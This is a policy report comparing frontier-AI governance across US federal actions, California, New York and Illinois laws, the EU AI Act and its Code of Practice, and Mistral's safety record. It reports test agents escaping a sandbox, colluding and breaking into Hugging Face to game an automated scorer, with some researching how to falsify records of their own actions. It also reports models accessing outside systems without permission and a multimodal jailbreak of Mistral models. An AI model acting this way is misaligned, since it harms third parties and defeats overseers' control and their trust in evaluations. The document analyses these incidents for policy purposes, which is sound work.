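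A common scale would make the next dispute easier to settle, because officials and developers could argue about the same measurements. But the way the suspension happened may discourage openness. If a report of one narrow flaw can take a product away from hundreds of millions of users, a developer has a reason to keep such reports quiet. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe launches, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

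### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was next to limit a release. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 in three versions, the most powerful of which it called Sol, and said it was starting with a limited preview because the government had asked it to. About 20 companies received access with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Next Web (2026) describes this as the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list, and cites a Bloomberg report that officials approved the customers one by one.

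The government requested these limits without using any formal legal power, but it had shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier, which likely made the request harder to refuse. OpenAI complied but made its objections public. Sam Altman said the process was not "optimal", and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI did not want government-controlled access to become the norm. The administration approved a general launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Quartz (2026) reports that Sol reached the public two days later.

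For those two weeks, OpenAI was in much the same position as a Chinese company waiting for the CAC to approve a chatbot. But unlike a Chinese applicant, which can read the standard it has to meet, OpenAI had to negotiate, and the June order gave it no published pass mark.

The delay gave federal agencies more time to evaluate the model, and OpenAI said it would continue its own testing during the preview. Some of OpenAI's tests covered dangers that the June order leaves out, such as how well Sol could control its written reasoning, an ability that would help a model hide its intentions from people monitoring it. OpenAI considers a low rate reassuring, but Sol's rate was 1.3%, about triple the previous model's 0.4%. Under the order, even a much larger increase would not be a reason for government review.

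### The White House accord

By September, several developers had admitted that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

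The accord calls for four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outsider should also check them, and an independent board committee should oversee the other three layers.

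The accord was the first of Washington's interventions to cover training as well as release, which matters because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. It was also the weakest legally, since it creates no new duties and only mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

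In early October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The incident was minor compared with the Hugging Face attack, but it shows that officials were starting to look at models acting on their own as well as at people misusing them. The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate late notification, but its first official meeting did not discuss new rules.

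The accord had no deadlines until December, when each company agreed to the steps listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

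Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety teams, so the auditors are the more significant part for them. An outsider who can see a company's controls could find weaknesses that its public reports leave out. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and writes the standards the auditor will apply. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet all of its deadlines and still train its next model before any audit is finished.

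### Which dangers got attention

The Action Plan had covered biosecurity and cyberattacks, but by June 2026 official concern had narrowed to hackers and foreign spies. At the end of June, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, but his comparison was also about power between states. Official concern widened again with the September accord. The task force has since commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects.

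As the government took on more kinds of risk, its powers to address them became weaker. It used compulsion against a developer's models only with the stated aim of keeping them from foreign militaries, and it relies on a pledge to address biological weapons and loss of control. It was reasonable to begin with cyberattacks, because they were the most immediate danger in mid-2026 and agencies could measure a model's hacking skill more easily than its tendency to deceive. But those reasons do not explain why the government has no way to delay a model that fails a biological test.

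Company disclosures probably did more than state direction to widen official concern in the autumn. The accord's language on unintended hacking closely matches the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reported. By June, Washington had taken a much larger role in model releases without paying more attention to loss of control, a subject that became prominent only after models had broken into real systems. China's concern had grown in a similar way.

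Even so, the Fable 5 suspension is the clearest case of any government stopping a frontier model over a danger such as cyberattacks. China has a formal veto over public launches, but no comparable use of it is publicly known. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the United States does not leave such decisions entirely to industry. It does not show that a standing power to block models is more likely to be used against catastrophic risks.

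### Technical expertise and authority

Critics can argue that Washington has adopted one of the main weaknesses of the Chinese system, in which the people who study frontier risks have little power to act on them. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other public institutes test models for loss of control, but the CAC decides on launches using a standard that doesn't cover that risk. In the United States, CAISI evaluates frontier models, but the NSA director, the commerce secretary and the intelligence director hold the authority to act.

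The comparison is only partly fair. The June order gives the main technical judgment on cyberattacks to the NSA, one of the world's most expert organisations. The comparison is more convincing for biology and alignment, which are not the NSA's specialities. It also fits the suspension of Fable 5, because Lutnick acted without an interagency review even though CAISI belongs to his department. American developers, however, can challenge officials more openly than Chinese developers usually do. Anthropic published a technical rebuttal as soon as it received the order and has fought the Pentagon's designation in court.

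CNAS, a Washington think tank focused on national security, has proposed a way to bring more expertise into the government's decisions (CNAS, 2026). CAISI and the NSA would meet model developers every month to compare new attacks with the available defences. The government would also collect reports of jailbreaks in one place, assess how serious each one is, and respond accordingly. A narrow flaw might lead to a quick repair, and officials would reserve suspension for jailbreaks that gave attackers a major new ability. The proposal would not need a new regulator, but it would require the administration to let CAISI's findings influence decisions that it currently leaves to security officials and the commerce secretary.

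## California, New York and Illinois turn company policies into law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that set out in advance what AI developers must do about catastrophic risk. The export letter, request and pledge that the federal government used to control model releases in 2026 did not do this. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. The laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, which companies had been writing voluntarily since 2023. They leave most of the framework's content to the companies, partly because California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that required more.

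### The vetoed bill

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have regulated conduct as well as disclosure. The version that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed required developers to be able to shut a model down and, from 2028, to hire outside auditors. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were and be able to cut off a training run. A new Frontier Model Division would have overseen these rules, and the state attorney general would have enforced them.

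Many developers objected that they could be held liable for what other people did with their models. This was a particular problem for Meta, which could not shut down its open-weight models once it had released them. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier AI. As Anthropic had asked, legislators dropped the new division and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill.

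KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Newsom's veto message, which warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". The same objection applies to the law Newsom signed a year later, which also covers only the largest models and exempts developers with modest revenue from its main duties. The vetoed bill and the signed law differed more in how much they required of developers.

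### Three laws with similar duties

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, sets no safety standards of its own. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, legislators tried to satisfy opponents by removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

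New York's RAISE Act started out stricter and ended up close to California's law. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* reported that the bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that fines could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes to it. The resulting amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one.

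Illinois's SB 315 restored the audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York removed its requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Illinois legislators also faced strong lobbying against the bill, though not from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

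The main terms below come from sources including the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed or operated in New York; universities exempt | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
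| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Closely follows California's definition | Mass casualties or property damage through help with weapons, autonomous attacks or escape from the developer's control |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
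| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with confidential reporting channels |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that only just reaches the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of its annual revenue for a first violation. A laboratory with billions from investors but revenue below the threshold could train one of the most capable models without having to publish a framework.

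Unlike California's law, New York's requires large developers to register with the state and gives officials the authority to write further rules. The states also acted under federal pressure. IAPP notes that the RAISE Act was the first major state AI law to pass after a White House executive order that threatened states with lawsuits and reduced broadband funding over such laws.

### Who sets the threshold and decides on release

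Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do about the danger. The developer chooses the threshold, the tests and the safeguards, and it doesn't need official approval to release the model. The attorney general can fine a company that breaks its own published rules, but the law doesn't let the attorney general order stricter ones.

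OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 showed how much California's SB 53 leaves to the company. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cyberattacks, and its framework appeared to require, at that level, protections against the model acting on its own in harmful ways. OpenAI launched it without all of them. The company said in its safety report that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the protections only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the launch violated SB 53. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI believes it complied and that the attorney general's department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

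OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and decided that it could release the model. A court could still reject OpenAI's interpretation, so the law is more than a formality. But a company that had never promised those protections could have released the same model without dispute.

The Midas Project made a second complaint in September, after OpenAI released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. The alleged offence was again breaking a specific promise, so lawyers advising a developer could reasonably conclude that vague promises are safer.

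SB 53 also lets a company weaken its promises, as long as it publishes the revised framework and justifies the revision. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its unconditional pledge to hold back dangerous models, and SB 53 did not prohibit the change.

Illinois's audits will address part of this problem. An auditor could have questioned the ambiguous clause in OpenAI's framework before a watchdog did. But, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains, the audits check whether companies follow their own standards, so an auditor who thought a threshold was far too high could not fail the company for it.

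### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. Agents running on several models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its role five days later.

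OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company in July and August and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, though many reports said they were trying to steal the answers. Flaws in the test had made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents began looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined regardless. Better protection for the answer key would not stop agents whose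 aim is to fool the scorer.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR also admits that, while editing, it was aware that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Even so, the public learned far more from this arrangement than from any state law.

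### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's emergency services office, which receives incident reports under SB 53, decided that the break-in did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these.

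One category in the law requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour. KQED takes this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, but that is debatable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and METR found agents researching how to falsify the records of their own actions without being asked. The Institute for Law & AI compared the definitions in all three states and concluded that whether the breach triggered mandatory disclosure was "far from clear".

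If experts cannot agree on whether such a prominent case qualifies, developers can easily justify not reporting smaller ones. A report would also have gone to the emergency services office, not to the public. KQED points out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures by late July, but other companies may also have had them. Meta announced one soon afterwards.

Unlike Chinese registration, SB 53 covers models that a company has not released. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Developers make these assessments themselves, so a company that doesn't know its agents are escaping cannot report it.

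OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A broader reporting duty would burden OpenAI less than it would a competitor that has kept quiet, since OpenAI has already faced the embarrassment of disclosure. The duty would still be useful, because reports on escapes that hurt nobody would let officials see a pattern before someone is hurt.

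### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, general laws that long predate frontier AI. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, used a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

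Bonta also alleges that the break-in was not an isolated case. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details and of answering subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. Without those details, it is hard to tell how many of these cases resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many were trivial.

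California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct at issue, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Other laboratories may have the same problem, but that would not make OpenAI's precautions adequate.

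Bonta's suit could affect safety practice more than SB 53 has. The nuisance claim concerns how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 leaves to the company, and a court could put conditions on that testing. The deception claim relies on OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, so voluntary promises could lead to liability. Companies might respond by promising less. SB 53 limits that response somewhat, because a large developer cannot withdraw its framework, though it can make it vague.

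### Whether the laws only codify existing practice

Sceptics can fairly argue that these laws require leading developers to do what they were already doing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks well before SB 53. Legislators then removed most of the provisions that would have forced companies to go further.

But companies published new documents as the deadline approached. In December 2025, about two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that covered cyberattacks, for which its Responsible Scaling Policy had set no formal threshold. Musk's xAI dated a new framework 31 December, the day before the law took effect. Companies evidently finish documents when they have a fixed date to meet, as Meta did with the voluntary Seoul deadline.

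The timing does not prove that SB 53 was responsible for everything in the frameworks. The EU's comparable duties had started to apply in August 2025, and a company preparing to meet them would already have had much of the text it needed for California. Longer frameworks were also not always stricter. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. State law has so far influenced companies' written policies more than their decisions about when to stop development.

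The audits, incident reports and employee protections are the main parts of these laws that go beyond existing practice. The audits do not begin until 2028, and the reporting duty missed its first major test. Whistleblower protection may matter sooner. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI employees told Axios anonymously that they feared their companies' unreleased models. SB 53 protects safety staff who take such a concern to the attorney general, but New York's law has no similar protection.

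## The EU's Code of Practice and the case of Mistral

In 2024, a year before California, the EU passed a law imposing duties on developers of the most capable AI models. Because European companies train very few such models, EU officials are less tied to the industry's success than China's planners are. That independence has not made European developers careful. Mistral, Europe's best-known AI company, signed the EU's Code of Practice but has published no safety framework.

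### Which models the AI Act covers

All providers of general-purpose models have some duties under the AI Act, such as documenting the model and adopting a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that only the most advanced models make possible. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

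Before training a model, developers can estimate how much compute it will use, but they cannot reliably predict its dangerous abilities. However, the compute threshold becomes less useful as more companies reach it. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risk, assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the European Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

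### From identifying a risk to deciding on release

The Act is vague about how a developer should assess systemic risk, so the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 to fill in the detail. Companies may sign it or show that they comply with the Act in some other way. The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

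A company that follows the chapter reaches a release decision in six steps.

1. The company writes a safety framework with measurable levels of risk, based on what models can do, and the safeguards each level requires. It gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
2. It lists the systemic risks its model could create. It has to look beyond the four named risks, for example at threats to public health or fundamental rights.
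3. It works out how each harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Independent outsiders usually have to test the model too.
4. It compares the results with its risk levels and leaves a safety margin, in case the tests missed something or attackers defeat the safeguards.
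5. It goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the model again.
6. It sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision by the time of launch. The Office can allow up to 15 business days more for the full version.

The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under California's SB 53, but unlike SB 53, the Code requires it to justify that decision with detailed evidence, including test results and samples of the model's answers. The Code makes no exception for a company racing a careless competitor. Anthropic has dropped the unconditional pledge in its own policy, but as a signatory of the Code it has still promised to proceed only when it judges the risk acceptable.

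The chapter's exemptions are more worrying. A company can skip outside testing and publication for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model already on the market when the Code came out can serve as the reference, even if it never had the full assessment, as long as the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company also doesn't have to protect a model's weights from theft if some open-weight model is more capable. The second exemption is reasonable while open models are harmless, but it has the same weakness as DeepSeek's tiers.

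### How the Code was drafted and who signed it

Drafting took nine months and included several rounds of feedback from companies, civil society groups and independent experts. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, contained 16 commitments on systemic risk and no numerical performance indicators. Model providers had their own workshops as well as the general working groups, which gave them an extra chance to influence the text.

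The final chapter has ten commitments. The texts do not show who obtained each change, and merging commitments does not always weaken them. Still, several provisions clearly suit developers. Small companies can submit less detailed reports, and signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Civil society groups also got some of what they wanted. Rights groups and members of the European Parliament had objected that the third draft made it optional to assess many threats to fundamental rights. The final version requires companies to consider such threats, although only the four named risks are included automatically. Companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their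 findings.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories of the whole Code. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports the positions of other leading developers. It collects evidence on nine companies for a panel of experts to grade.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 14 others |
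| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Declined to sign | Meta |
| No public position | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

Meta said that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta still has to obey the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies that signed expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

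A company's signature on the safety chapter is weak evidence of how dangerous its models are. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider may sign the chapter even if it has no systemic-risk model and no plans for one.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that developers generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

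The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first tool and says the office will use formal powers when dialogue is not enough. Starting with dialogue makes sense because the office needs companies to explain unfamiliar technology, but it also lets a reluctant company delay.

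The break-in at Hugging Face tested this approach days before the powers took effect. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. As written, that duty fits the break-in far better than California's does. On 31 July, the Commission said it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about recent hacking by their models (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

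The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose company represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties, and describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. The tone became harsher in September, when Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

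By mid-October, the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Security includes whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission had also called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss of control and models that improve themselves.

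These are requests and warnings, and no penalty has followed. The Commission may also lack the power to go further, because the Act exempts research, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers testing inside a laboratory. The Commission's best reply would be that the agents attacked real organisations outside the test. It could add that the Code's signatories agree that they should manage risks during development as well as after launch. However, a voluntary code cannot extend a law, so this second argument would be harder to make against Meta, which did not sign. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules, like China's launch veto, do not cover testing inside a laboratory.

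Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit, better pay for technical staff and much faster recruitment. They also found that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. A small team can read what developers send it, but would struggle to repeat their tests on several new models a month.

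### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its technology rules. The amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, a category based on how people use AI, not on how capable the model is. High-risk systems include software for sorting job applications and AI in medical devices. Gao reports that the rules for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

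The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. The EU thus gave businesses more time to comply with its rules on hiring software and medical devices while starting to enforce its rules on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is partly because thousands of European companies build or use high-risk systems, but few train a model above the compute threshold, so many more of them stood to gain from delaying the high-risk rules.

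### Mistral's backers and lobbying

Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, invested early and again later. In September 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML announced a €1.3 billion investment in Mistral, part of a €1.7 billion funding round, and became its largest shareholder. American venture capital firms and the chipmaker Nvidia also own stakes. Mistral is therefore a private company with some public money. It also has a great deal of political goodwill, and President Emmanuel Macron has publicly urged people to use its chatbot.

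Mistral lobbied against regulating models while legislators were negotiating the Act in 2023. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should cover products that use AI, not the general-purpose models inside them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, also campaigned for lighter rules. That November, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that general-purpose models be subject to codes of conduct, initially without penalties, instead of binding duties. The final Act imposed binding duties, but companies help define them through the Code of Practice, much as the three governments wanted.

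In July 2025 Mensch joined dozens of European executives in asking the EU to suspend parts of the Act for two years, including the duties for general-purpose models. Mistral signed the Code the same month. These positions are compatible, since a company can oppose a law and still want the simplest way to comply with it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mensch said in 2025 that the Act was far from ideal but workable, and that it was not Europe's biggest problem.

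### What Mistral has published on safety

Mistral also signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no such framework, no detailed specification of how Mistral's models should behave, and no public commitment to report incidents to governments. The institute's experts gave Mistral the lowest grade of the nine companies they assessed.

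The institute campaigns for strict AI rules. Mistral did not answer its survey, so the company may have safeguards the experts could not see. Under the Code, Mistral could have given the AI Office a full framework without publishing it. It more clearly failed to keep its Seoul promise, because it had promised to publish a framework.

In May 2025 a security company tested two Mistral models that process both images and text, hiding its instructions inside image files to get around text filters. Newswav's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* reports that they were 18 to 40 times more likely than the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. That gap is too wide to ignore, even though the test did not measure whether the answers would have helped anyone build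 a weapon and a security company has a commercial interest in alarming results.

Mensch is skeptical of warnings about catastrophe. In 2024 he said that the rhetoric about artificial general intelligence "is about creating God" and that there was little scientific evidence for claims about AI-aided bioweapons. In February 2026 he called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics" and argued that some large companies exaggerate the danger to obtain rules that would shut out smaller competitors. He considers AI's influence on how people think and vote the biggest near-term risk.

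His suspicion is understandable, because complicated rules do favour companies with large legal departments. But the institute's record of lobbying on the AI Act shows that OpenAI, Google and Meta all worked to weaken the Act's rules for general-purpose models in 2023, on much the same side as Mistral. Agents from several companies have also now broken into outside systems, which weakens the claim that the dangers are speculative, at least for cyberattacks and loss of control. If mass influence is the main danger, Mistral could start by publishing tests for it, since harmful manipulation is one of the four risks the Code names.

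### Why strict rules and a weak record coexist

Late enforcement explains part of the contrast. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the AI Office could punish anyone, so Mistral's record covers a period when it risked little by doing nothing. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before any of them faced a fine in Europe, so weak enforcement allowed Mistral to wait but doesn't explain why it did.

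Company size is a poor explanation for failing to publish a framework. Mistral has far less money and computing power than OpenAI or Google, which would limit expensive work such as long laboratory trials, but a framework costs little by comparison. Anthropic was less than three years old when it published its first framework, and Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a single round. The Code also lets small companies submit simplified reports and offers possible help from the AI Office with outside evaluation, so the law already makes some allowance for size.

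Model capability is a better reason, at least for Mistral's lack of advanced testing. Its models trail the leading American ones, and the Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with frontier abilities. A company several months behind can reasonably run fewer tests for abilities that even stronger models lack. However, without testing, it can't know that its model is behind in every dangerous area. Mistral also publishes many of its models' weights, so it can't correct a mistake by withdrawing them. Being behind also doesn't explain why its models answered dangerous questions more readily than stronger ones did.

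The wish for a national champion clearly influenced the politics of the Act, since three governments argued for lighter rules while Mistral was becoming Europe's main hope in AI. That wish is harder to connect to Mistral's own conduct. Bpifrance could have required a published safety framework as a condition of its investment, but if it did, Mistral has not complied. European support has brought Mistral money and attention but has not visibly raised its safety standards.

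Unlike China, the EU separates the roles of investor and regulator. The French government has a financial stake in Mistral, but the AI Office in Brussels does not, so the Office's officials can demand Mistral's framework without judging their own investment. They still work for a Commission that wants a European AI industry and listens to national governments. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the first requests, so it is not publicly known whether Mistral was one of them.

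Mensch's views may explain Mistral's missing framework better than its size or capability does. He doubts the danger of catastrophe, and his company has not published even the policy it promised. Anthropic's founders feared catastrophe and acted early. When industry directs AI development, a company's early precautions depend heavily on what its leaders believe. The AI Act can now compel Mistral to assess these risks if one of its models meets the systemic-risk criteria, but the public may never see the results because the Code lets companies share much of them only with the AI Office.

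## Measured differences between developers in the three jurisdictions

In the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, American developers scored much higher on average than Chinese ones, and Mistral came last. But the gap between the best and worst American companies was almost twice the gap between the two national averages, and the national gap nearly disappeared in the part of the index that draws most on how models behave.

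### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. It mainly chose companies whose models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in April 2026, and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, along with companies' answers to a 35-question survey.

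Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise. They graded against fixed standards, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

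| Company | Country | Overall score | Existential safety | Current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
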